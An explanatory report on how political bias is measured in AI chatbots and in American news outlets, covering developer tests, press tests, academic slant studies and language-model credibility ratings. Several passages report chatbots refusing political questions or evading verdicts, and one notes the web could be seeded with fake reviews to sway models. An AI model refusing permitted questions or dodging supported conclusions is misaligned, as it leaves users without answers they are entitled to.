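- covering one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

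This test largely measures whether a model gives the arguments and no verdict. A model loses marks for giving its own opinion or refusing to discuss the topic, so a good score is evidence that OpenAI's models follow the policy, not that the policy is right. Other testers reward different behaviour. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that most chatbots' safeguards against politicisation were easy to get around, and named Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as exceptions because they repeatedly refused to answer political quiz questions. OpenAI's grader might have counted some of those refusals as bias.

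OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's test gives a model 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair covering one topic from opposing political perspectives, such as a request to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and a request to defend the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample. Human graders agreed with one another on 85% in a similar exercise.

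Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as about equal. The comparison may favour Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged the other side. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%, so most answers contained no opposing view. That may be fine when the user asked for an argument on one side.

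### What users and reporters found

Shibu (2025) reports in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* that three outside researchers, Westwood, Hall and Justin Grimmer, collected more than 180,000 judgements from the public of 24 models' answers to questions on 30 issues. They concluded that leading models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all showed political bias. Schaul adds that the judges were a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views.

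That preference is some of the best evidence for withholding verdicts, at least on policy questions such as taxes. But the study measures how slanted an answer seems, and opposing partisans can see opposite slants in the same material, as the students in the Beirut experiment did. If Democrats and Republicans agreed that an answer leans left, that would be more convincing than either party's opinion alone.

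The Post adapted the same researchers' questions for its own test in June 2026. It told six models to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder gives the results by model. Four of the six developers also appear in Anthropic's test.

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test (November 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test (June 2026) |
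|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The developers rank in the same order in both tests, though several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The scores look very different because the testers asked for different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still mention only one side when answering a question in at most 30 words.

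OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test. The writer got similar results with the Post's instructions, then removed, in turn, the word limit, the rest of the system prompt, and the questions that did not divide the parties. This left only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

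| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's prompt included an instruction not to give "the essay" a title. The writer suspects the word "essay" encouraged one-sided answers, although the differences were within the margin of error.

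So the Post's 80% figure describes very short answers, which few people ask for. But in the rerun, under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Most of those answers also included the right-leaning arguments. A model can therefore present both sides and still convey a verdict through emphasis and wording, and a tester who only checks for both sides will miss it.

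These scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI introduced a new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, thirteen days after the Post published its results for GPT-5.5.

### Would these tests catch a false claim about an outlet?

Suppose a model writes that Ad Fontes Media scores the New York Times at −27.82, when the real score is −7.82, and then gives the views of the paper's critics and defenders politely and at equal length. The answer has none of OpenAI's five faults, and the Post's reporter would have marked it as containing both sides. Most of the public would not know the real score, so the error would affect their ratings only if it made the answer seem slanted.

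Anthropic's graders check whether the evidence in each pair of answers is similarly strong, but not whether it is true. A model that invented equally impressive evidence against Fox News and MS NOW could get full marks. A truthful model might lose marks if one outlet had published many more false stories than the other, because its case against that outlet would be stronger.

OpenAI also left web search out of its test because searching involves separate systems for choosing sources. But a model answering a question about an outlet will often search for ratings and polls, and it can easily pick a poor or outdated page. One of OpenAI's sample prompts contains a claim about the press, asking why the media is "so opposed to women having kids young". The grader checks whether the answer treats the user and the various viewpoints fairly, but none of the five faults covers whether the claim is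 true.

OpenAI has a broader test that covers honesty and accuracy as well as objectivity. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the *Model Spec* on 87% of prompts. The test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule, so it can't show much about any one kind of question.

A test by the company Forum AI comes closest to what is needed, because it covers factual accuracy and sourcing as well as bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. About 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources, but that figure cannot be compared with the other tests' scores because it combines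 three faults. To catch errors about outlets, a tester would have to ask about named outlets and check the replies against the ratings, polls and studies they cite.

### Evasion and false balance

Many people will suspect that a model that gives no verdict is dodging the question, and sometimes they will be right. In OpenAI's example, the model flips an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate. That may be a harmless joke about a debating topic, but it would be a bad answer to someone deciding which newspaper to buy.

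False balance is the more serious danger, because testers can mistake it for neutrality. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. That counts as balance under the Post's method, and Gemini got the best score of any model. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor Schaul interviewed, says neutrality is only one of the values people care about. Schaul also reports that many scholars think a middle position tends to benefit the stronger side.

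Defenders of the policy can reply that a model can withhold its verdict and still give all the evidence. It can tell the user that one side's argument is weak, that a study has a flaw, or that a claim is false. If four good studies find that a newspaper leans left and one poor study finds the opposite, the model can report that. Users will know which way the evidence points and can decide for themselves whether to call the lean bias.

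This is a good reply about bias, but it doesn't work as well for slant. Suppose several newer studies with different benchmarks agreed with Groseclose and Milyo that Fox's Special Report is right of centre. A model that listed them all but declined to write "Fox leans right" would be evading an obvious conclusion, and some users would take the omission as a sign of doubt. The argument about norms doesn't justify this evasion, because a slant score does not depend on what anyone thinks is fair.

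Giving the evidence in full also takes space. In the LessWrong rerun, removing the 30-word limit cut the share of one-sided answers from 80% to 62% for GPT-5.5 and from 38% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.8. But someone who wants a quick answer on a phone will not read five studies with their benchmarks. The model has to choose two or three, and its choice can favour one side as much as a verdict would. A short, hedged conclusion may then be more honest than a short selection of arguments, because the user can see what the model is claiming.

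The case for withholding a verdict is strongest when the evidence is mixed or the user hasn't explained what they mean by bias. Users can often make their meaning clear by asking a more specific question. If someone asks whether Fox News gives both parties' candidates equal airtime, they have chosen the standard, and if the model has a recent count, it should give them the result. If they ask only whether Fox is biased, the model can state an assumption about what they mean and answer on that basis, as OpenAI advises for ambiguous requests.

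## Where measurements of the same outlet disagree

Users who say exactly what they mean by "biased" can still get opposite answers from two careful studies. Groseclose and Milyo scored 20 outlets and put the Wall Street Journal's news pages furthest to the left. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, scored 15 and put the Journal third from the right. One of the studies may be wrong, but they also define the centre differently, sample different parts of the paper and cover different years, any of which could explain the gap.

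### Newspapers compared with justices and voters

Editorials are easier to place politically than news because their writers say which side they are on. Ho and Quinn (2008), in *Measuring Explicit Political Positions of Media*, collected more than 1,500 editorials in which 25 large American newspapers took positions on 495 Supreme Court cases from 1994 to 2004. In an article for Stanford Law School, Ho and Quinn describe the result as an estimate of how each newspaper would have voted as a tenth justice.

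The method comes from standardised testing, where examiners compare students who have answered the same questions. Each justice and newspaper has a position x on a line from liberal to conservative, and each case has a dividing point c. In a simple version of such a model, the chance of taking the conservative side is

1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − c)))

where b is how sharply the case separates liberals from conservatives. The justices' votes largely determine b and c for each case, and a newspaper's editorials then determine its x. A newspaper that took the liberal side even when John Paul Stevens was the only justice to do so would end up near him or further left.

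According to *The Role of Theory and Evidence in Media Regulation and Law* (2009), a later article by the same pair, the New York Times was just to the left of Stevens. The Journal's editorial page was the fourth most conservative of the 25. Investor's Business Daily was closest to Antonin Scalia.

Eighteen of the 25 newspapers were probably to the left of the median justice. According to the abstract that Good Authority reproduces, this may only reflect the sample, since large papers in big cities tend to be liberal. The benchmark is also a problem for comparing newspapers with the public. The median justice in those years was Sandra Day O'Connor or Anthony Kennedy, both Ronald Reagan appointees, and the average American may have been to the left of either.

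Puglisi and Snyder compare editorial pages with voters directly. Many states put policy questions to a public vote, and newspapers publish recommendations on these ballot propositions. If a newspaper recommends the liberal side and most people vote for the conservative one, the newspaper is to the left of the state's median voter on that question. Agreement with the majority is less informative, because a newspaper well to the left of the median voter would also support a popular liberal proposal. Puglisi and Snyder's main score therefore uses only the disagreements:

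score = (conservative disagreements − liberal disagreements) / all disagreements

A newspaper that opposed the majority eight times, taking the conservative side in five cases and the liberal side in three, would score (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. Scores can range from −1 to +1.

Puglisi and Snyder gathered 30,525 endorsements from 1996 to 2012. The average score was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.07, so they found no overall lean. In California, 31 newspapers were to the right of the state's median voter and 25 were to the left.

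This average combines large differences in opposite directions. Voters chose the conservative side on 68% of propositions about gay rights, but newspapers recommended it only 3% of the time. On the minimum wage, voters chose the conservative side on 14% of propositions, but newspapers recommended it almost 78% of the time. A reader who cared about only one of these issues could fairly call the editorial pages left-wing or right-wing, depending on which issue it was.

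The score shows the direction of a newspaper's disagreements with voters but not how far apart they are. A newspaper that opposed the majority on 10 of 200 propositions, always from the left, would score −1, and so would one that opposed it on 100, also always from the left. The method also can't score the outlets users are most likely to ask about. New York state held only 11 propositions in the period, and Puglisi and Snyder could not classify any of them as left against right.

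They argue that their result also applies to news pages. They counted partisan phrases, and stories about each party's scandals, in the news and editorial pages of the same newspapers. On scales from −1 to +1, the news pages were on average 0.06 more Republican than the editorials on the phrase measure and 0.05 more on the scandal measure. If editorials are balanced and news is close to editorials, news should be balanced too.

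That inference works only if a neutral news page and a neutral editorial page would get the same score. Puglisi and Snyder concede that nobody knows what a neutral newspaper would score. Republicans controlled Congress in the years the phrases were drawn from, so even a neutral reporter might have quoted Republicans more often. An editorial writer has less need to quote whoever is in power, and this alone could make the news pages look more Republican than the editorial pages.

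The result also depends on which voters an outlet is compared with. Puglisi and Snyder's method places the Los Angeles Times to the right of the median voter in Los Angeles County, while Groseclose and Milyo put its news pages 20 points to the left of the national centre. Both results could be correct, since the county is much more liberal than the country and the first result is about editorials and the second about news.

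### Equal treatment as the benchmark

Some researchers avoid choosing a central politician or voter. They ask whether outlets treat the parties alike.

Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, tested this on unemployment, which usually hurts the president's party. They counted newspaper articles about unemployment from 1996 to 2005, under Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush. Leaving out some control variables, they fitted this equation for each newspaper:

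share of articles about unemployment = α + βU + γD + δ(U × D)

Here U is the unemployment rate, and D is 1 under Clinton and 0 under Bush. When unemployment rises by one point, the share of articles rises by β under Bush and by β + δ under Clinton. A negative δ means the newspaper paid less attention to high unemployment under the Democrat.

The New York Times had a δ of −0.075, the Los Angeles Times −0.19, and the Detroit Free Press +0.136. The Fresno Bee was at one extreme with −0.87, a big difference for a newspaper that devoted only 1.35% of its articles to unemployment on average.

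Larcinese and colleagues then compared newspapers by the candidates they endorsed. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, strongly Republican newspapers ran about 10% fewer articles on it under Bush than under Clinton, while strongly Democratic ones ran about 7% more. But coverage of the budget deficit varied with the politics of a newspaper's market rather than its endorsements, and coverage of inflation varied with neither.

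Larcinese and colleagues claim to measure only newspapers' relative positions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and two wars probably displaced some economic news under Bush, so even a perfectly fair newspaper could have a positive δ, and zero is not necessarily neutral. The study does show that a newspaper's opinions can differ considerably from its reporting. The Times had an endorsement score of 0.50, well on the Democratic side of a scale where more than half of newspapers fell between −0.35 and 0.24, but its unemployment coverage was near the middle.

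Hassell, Holbein and Miles tested equal treatment with a field experiment in *There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover* (2020). They emailed political journalists about a candidate for a state legislature and randomly varied the candidate's ideology. The journalists were about equally willing to cover conservatives and liberals. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the early decision of whether to cover a candidate, but the experiment doesn't show how the journalists would have written about the candidates, and it doesn't score individual outlets.

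Budak and colleagues had people read the finished articles. They started with 803,146 articles that 15 outlets published online in 2013, and used software to find the 14% about politics. 749 online workers rated 10,502 of these. Each worker said how positive or negative an article was towards Democrats, and separately towards Republicans, on a five-point scale. Answers that favour Democrats or hurt Republicans count as −0.5 or −1, and the opposite answers as +0.5 or +1. An article's score is the average of the two answers, so one somewhat negative about Democrats and neutral about Republicans scores (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

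The Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. Fox would get its score if 44% of its articles were like that example and the rest were neutral. Fox's news reports averaged 0.03 and its opinion pieces 0.28. The workers judged about 70% of the Times's news reports to be neutral, 20% to favour Democrats and 10% to favour Republicans. Budak and colleagues conclude that the major outlets are much more alike than most people believe.

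The outlets' reputations probably had little effect on these scores. Half of the ratings came from workers who could see the outlet's name, and those ratings were similar to the ones from workers who could not. The main results use only the ratings from workers who could not see the name. Baum and Gussin found that a network's name changed how biased a report seemed, but they asked people about bias, whereas Budak's workers judged how an article treated each party.

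A more serious limitation is that the questions were only about the parties. An article could argue for a liberal policy, mention neither party and score zero, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge. The articles were also from 2013, a year with no presidential or midterm election. And a rating of an article's text doesn't capture how prominently the outlet displayed it. Marginal Revolution's *New data on media bias* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study of more than 100,000 articles from the Times and the Journal. The study found that an article's political slant affected how long it stayed on the homepage, even after accounting for readers' interest. Budak and colleagues found almost the same scores when they sampled only homepage articles, so placement may not matter much to an outlet's average.

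### Scores from audiences and guests

Other measures score an outlet by the average politics of its readers instead of by its content, on the theory that people choose the outlet closest to their own views. Budak and colleagues point out that these audience-based scores can rank outlets but can't show how far apart they are.

Suppose readers are evenly distributed on a scale from 0 to 100, with one outlet at 49 and another at 51. If everyone chooses the closer outlet, the first gets all the readers below 50 and the second gets all those above. Their audiences then average 25 and 75, a difference of 50 points, although the outlets themselves are only 2 points apart.

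The theory can also get the direction wrong, as with the Journal. Its regular users are slightly to the left of the average American adult in Shearer and colleagues' survey, and Budak and colleagues cite an earlier audience-based study that also put the paper on the left. But many people read the Journal for business news. An investor may tolerate a newspaper's politics to get its market reports, in which case the investor's own politics are poor evidence of the newspaper's.

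Kim, Lelkes and McCrain's *Measuring Dynamic Media Bias* (2022) scores cable channels by their guests' political donations. It found that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election and left after the 2018 midterms. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) instead studied what people said on the same channels, and found that Fox moved right after 2016 while CNN and MSNBC moved sharply left.

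The guests and the language may really have moved in different directions. Every channel had more reason to invite Republicans after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016, though Democrats took back the House in 2018. If a presenter spends ten minutes of an interview attacking a Republican senator's record, the channel moves right on the measure of guests and left on the measure of language. A user who asks whether MSNBC gives Republicans airtime needs the result for guests, while the result for language is more relevant to whether MSNBC treats them sympathetically.

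### Television news scored by a language model

Dutta and colleagues conducted by far the largest of these studies, covering 408,464 episodes of news programmes from January 2013 to March 2025 on Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC. They divided the transcripts into about 3.5 million segments of roughly 800 words, or five minutes of speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Scoring every segment this way would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller network to imitate GPT-4o's scores and used it on the rest.

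To check GPT-4o's scores, three trained research assistants rated 250 segments. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with the assistants about as closely as they agreed with one another, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

The main finding is that Fox was more consistently conservative than MSNBC was liberal. Over 90% of Fox's episodes were clearly conservative, with scores above 60. About 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's were clearly liberal, with scores below 40. Fox moved right after every election, whoever won. CNN and MSNBC moved left when Donald Trump took office and partly back under Joe Biden. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50 throughout.

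Fox's greater distance from 50 could partly be an effect of the scale. Dutta and colleagues identified eight features of partisan language and estimated how much each one moves a segment's score. Supporting Republican viewpoints moves the score 17.1 points to the right, but supporting Democratic viewpoints moves it only 10.4 points to the left. From the starting value of 50.4, a segment that supported Republicans, criticised Democrats and blamed them would move 32.5 points to the right, while one that did the same for the other side would move 27.7 points to the left. Either the conservative segments used these features more intensely, or GPT-4o gives the same behaviour more extreme scores when it favours the right.

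Counting how often each feature appears avoids most of this problem, and it also shows a difference. Fox supported Republican viewpoints in 69.8% of its segments and was negative about Democratic ones in 61.6%. MSNBC supported Democratic viewpoints in 39.3% and was negative about Republican ones in 52.5%. So Fox was probably more consistently partisan than MSNBC, though the size of the gap is less certain.

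These counts seem to contradict Budak and colleagues, who found that outlets show their politics by criticising one party more, not by praising the other. Conservative outlets in their study treated Republicans about the same way centrist outlets did. But Budak and colleagues studied web articles from a single year and asked whether each was positive about a party's members. A presenter can support a Republican position on immigration without praising any Republican, and Dutta and colleagues would count that as support.

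Dutta and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was simply recalling the broadcasts. It was not, because it agreed with the assistants just as well on segments that aired after its training data ended. But it could have learned from that data that Fox is conservative, and applied that reputation to any new transcript that named the channel or a well-known presenter. The test would not detect this, because Fox's reputation was much the same before and after the cut-off. The assistants could also have judged segments by the channel's reputation.

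Four other models, including xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, reproduced the main findings on a random sample. Dutta and colleagues report, however, that the models differed in political orientation and in how widely they spread their scores. The differences between channels persisted across models, but a channel's exact distance from 50 depended on which model scored it.

Dutta and colleagues also used the 250 segments to test older methods. They trained a model to place members of Congress by the two-word phrases in their speeches, an approach similar to Gentzkow and Shapiro's. It worked well on Congress, with a correlation of 0.85, but its correlation with the assistants' ratings of the television segments was only 0.225, evidently because presenters don't talk much like legislators. This is a good reason to distrust congressional phrases for judging a five-minute television segment, but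 it is weaker evidence against using them on a year of a newspaper's articles, where many random errors cancel out.

### Three outlets across the measures

A dash means that the measure did not cover the outlet.

| Measure | Centre | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groseclose and Milyo: groups cited in news | 50.1, the average in Congress (100 is most liberal) | 73.7, left | 85.1, further left | 39.7, right (Special Report only) |
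| Ho and Quinn: editorials, 1994–2004 | The median Supreme Court justice | Left of the most liberal justice | Fourth most conservative of 25 | – |
| Larcinese and colleagues: unemployment coverage, 1996–2005 | None, since positions are relative | −0.075, near the middle | – | – |
| Budak and colleagues: rated articles, 2013 | 0, equal treatment of the parties | −0.05, slightly left | Third most conservative of 15 | 0.11, slightly right |
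| Dutta and colleagues: television transcripts, 2013–2025 | 50, a language model's idea of neutral (100 is most conservative) | – | – | Monthly medians from 68.4 to 81.2, right |

The Times is to the left of Fox in both studies that scored the two. Budak and colleagues also compared them on 14 subjects, from healthcare to gun crime, and Fox was to the right on all of them.

Only the Journal's column contains a real reversal. Part of it arises because Ho and Quinn scored only editorials, which Groseclose and Milyo left out. A newspaper can publish conservative editorials while its news pages cite liberal groups. Budak and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Groseclose and Milyo's. They included both news and opinion articles, but the outlets' order was about the same when they used news reports alone.

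The two studies may disagree because the Journal changed owners between them, or because Groseclose and Milyo's four-month sample was unusual. The news pages may also have cited liberal groups while being harder on Democrats, since counting citations is different from rating how an article treats the parties. The simplest way to find out would be to apply both methods to the same Journal articles, but nobody has done that.

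### Order and distance from the centre

In his blog post *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, the statistician Andrew Gelman separated two steps in Groseclose's argument. The first orders the outlets, with Fox to the right of CNN. The second sets a centre, which makes Fox close to centrist and CNN biased to the left. Gelman was not convinced that Groseclose and Milyo had measured bias in this absolute sense.

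The studies in the table support his distinction. Groseclose and Milyo place the Times to the left of Fox, as do Budak and colleagues, but the two teams disagree about which outlet is closer to the centre. Groseclose and Milyo find that Fox's Special Report is closer, at 10.4 points away compared with 23.6 for the Times, while Budak and colleagues find that the Times is closer, at 0.05 compared with 0.11 for Fox.

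Moving the centre is enough to reconcile the two studies. Budak and colleagues' zero is 0.05 / 0.16, or about 31%, of the way from the Times to Fox. On Groseclose and Milyo's scale, that point is 73.7 − 0.31 × 34, or about 63, close to the 62.6 average of their 20 outlets. If Groseclose and Milyo had used that average as the centre instead of the average member of Congress, they would also have found Fox further from the centre than the Times. The comparison is rough because it sets one evening programme against a whole website from a decade later, but it suggests that what readers accept as neutral may be close to what the typical outlet publishes.

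The two studies also disagree about whether CBS Evening News or Fox's Special Report is closer to the centre, though both place CBS to the left of Fox. Groseclose and Milyo put CBS Evening News at 73.7, level with the Times and further from the centre than Special Report. Dutta and colleagues put CBS at about 50 and Special Report at 68.1, 18 points to the right.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different content. Crime and miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport fill about three-quarters of the broadcast networks' airtime in Dutta and colleagues' data, and these are the least partisan subjects on every channel. Groseclose and Milyo counted only stories that cited a policy group, which leaves out most weather reports. But the networks were also less partisan than the cable channels on every subject Dutta and colleagues examined, so content can't explain all of the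 disagreement. The different benchmarks and the years between the studies probably account for much of the rest.

Measures also disagree about changes over time. An analysis in the Star Tribune found that coverage on the websites of the Times, the Washington Post and CNN moved left on 25 of 29 domestic subjects between 2017–18 and 2021–22. But on television, CNN became more moderate after Biden's election, according to Dutta and colleagues. CNN's website and channel may have differed. The website analysis scores articles by their use of partisan terms, so its benchmark may also have moved. The Star Tribune piece notes that this method cannot distinguish media bias from asymmetric polarisation, in which one party changes more than the other.

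Even the agreement on order is limited to outlets that are far apart. Puglisi and Snyder compared their scores for newspapers' ballot recommendations with two measures of coverage. The correlation was 0.43 with partisan phrases and 0.39 with scandal stories. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two measures with correlation r put a random pair of newspapers in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

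This gives 64% for the phrases and 63% for the scandals, compared with 50% by chance. Random error in each measure lowers these figures, so the newspapers' true positions may agree better. But a model with only one such score for each of two ordinary local newspapers would have little basis for saying which was further left.

### Claims that survive a change of measure

A model can state with high confidence that Fox News is to the right of the New York Times, CNN and the broadcast networks. Studies find this whether they count citations or have people or language models judge the text, though not every study covers every pair. The Wall Street Journal's editorial page is clearly conservative, and the Times's is clearly liberal by American standards, judging by both its candidate endorsements and its views on Supreme Court cases.

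The Times's news pages are probably left of centre too. Groseclose and Milyo find this, and so do Budak and colleagues, though they use different benchmarks and differ widely on how far left. A model could write "leans left" with some confidence, but it should not add "strongly" or "slightly" without naming the measure. The studies conflict on which way the Journal's news pages lean, so a model should not claim a direction. It should report the conflict and avoid averaging the results into "centrist", which none of these studies found.

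Claims about which of two outlets is closer to the centre are the least reliable, because changing only the benchmark can reverse them. Groseclose and Milyo's work supports the claim that Special Report is closer to the centre than CBS's news, while work by Dutta and colleagues supports the opposite.

The evidence for a general left-wing lean in American newspapers is also weak. Ho and Quinn found most large editorial pages to the left of the median justice, but Puglisi and Snyder studied a much larger group of newspapers and found them balanced around their states' voters. The evidence is stronger on single issues. From 1996 to 2012, newspapers' editorial pages were far to the left of voters on gay marriage and far to the right of them on the minimum wage, and an AI can say so plainly to a user who asks about either.

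## What language models say about outlets now

When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score a television segment, they gave it the transcript. But someone who asks a chatbot whether Fox News is biased usually supplies only the name, so the chatbot has to rely on Fox's reputation unless it searches the web. Researchers have tested such answers by having models score or label outlets and comparing the results with expert ratings and polls. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

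### Ratings from a web address

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a site's web address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model knew nothing about the site. A February 2025 revision covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all since superseded. Yang and Menczer compared the scores with expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined from six sources, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

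All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9. GPT-4o's explanation, that Reuters is "widely respected in the journalism community", describes its reputation. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of a site in their training text. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Smaller models generally made more such mistakes, while larger ones more often declined to rate a site.

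On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. (A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.) If the models' differences from the experts were unrelated to each other, the correlation between two models would be only about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. So the models' ratings have a lot in common that the experts' ratings don't share, probably because the models learned from much the same text.

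The models' departures from the experts have a correlation of (0.79 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.72 after removing what each model shares with the experts. If those departures are errors, three models provide about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.72) = 1.2 independent ones. A user who gets the same answer to a question from three chatbots has learned little more than they would have from one.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found a much closer match with expert opinion, which they took from Media Bias/Fact Check alone. They questioned Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b on 27 American and 20 German outlets in English and German, using two wordings and repeating each prompt ten times. Language and wording made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Mixtral repeated its most common answer 98% of the time,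 Llama 95% and GPT-oss 87%. GPT-oss also refused about 9% of the prompts at first.

They also compared the models with polls that reported each party's views separately. These are the rank correlations for the American outlets:

| Whose ratings | With Media Bias/Fact Check | With Democrats | With Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant: the three models | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
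| Slant: Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Credibility: the three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Credibility: Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | −0.47 (not significant) |

Everyone, including Republicans, roughly agrees about outlets' slant. The models' credibility ratings follow Media Bias/Fact Check's closely, Democrats' loosely and Republicans' not at all. A model that wrote "Americans consider this paper reliable" based on its own impression could therefore easily be wrong, because the reputations it has learned are not the public's. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings look closer to Democrats' partly because they follow experts' ratings, which are also closer to Democrats'.

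The models may have memorised the expert ratings. GPT-oss named AllSides 45 times and Media Bias/Fact Check 88 times in its reasons, and Llama named one or the other four times. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that two of the three models were trained on the expert ratings, and that the researchers cannot tell whether close agreement comes from good judgement or from memory. Mixtral named neither rater, but it could still have learned from their pages.

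A model's agreement with raters is weak evidence that it judges outlets well, because it may have learned their ratings in training. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes a rating, other websites repeat it, and a developer trains a model on all of them. A researcher then asks the model about the outlet and finds that its answer matches Media Bias/Fact Check's. The two would match even if the original rating were wrong. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could exploit the way models learn from the web by filling it with fake reviews of news sites.

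### Criteria or memory

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, collected the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites, about half of which NewsGuard rates as reliable. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, all now superseded, to label each site "reliable" or "unreliable" from its homepage alone.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. A model that called every site unreliable would score 100% on this measure, so errors on reliable sites matter just as much. GPT-4o mini called a third of the reliable sites unreliable. The models also had trouble with sites that Media Bias/Fact Check gives "medium" credibility. GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of them unreliable, Llama 66%, and Gemini about half.

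Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords that justified each label. For reliable sites the models gave terms such as "factual reporting" and "neutral tone", and for unreliable ones "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". These resemble a professional rater's criteria. But when the models had to pick the words on the page that had decided the label, the most common for unreliable sites included "deep state", "trump" and "biden", even though a president's name is not a sign of inaccuracy.

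Removing the homepage made surprisingly little difference. With only the web address, Gemini's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Most homepages presumably show the outlet's name too, so the models may have relied partly on memory even when they had the homepage.

In a smaller test on 71 outlets, Loru and colleagues let Gemini and GPT choose their own criteria, open pages and search the web. They told the models to ignore what they already knew about each outlet and not to look up human ratings. The models listed sensible criteria, most often transparency. But Gemini opened individual articles for only 21% of the outlets and GPT for 33%, and their web searches were about as rare or rarer. Without opening an article, a model can hardly check whether a site publishes false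 stories.

In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, already an old model, whether an outlet was left or right on each of 16 policy areas, such as taxes, abortion and voter ID. They gave it the policy areas and definitions from Media Bias/Fact Check's method. They then trained a second program to turn the answers into an overall label of left, centre or right. Its labels matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 93.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% when they asked GPT-3.5 for the label directly.

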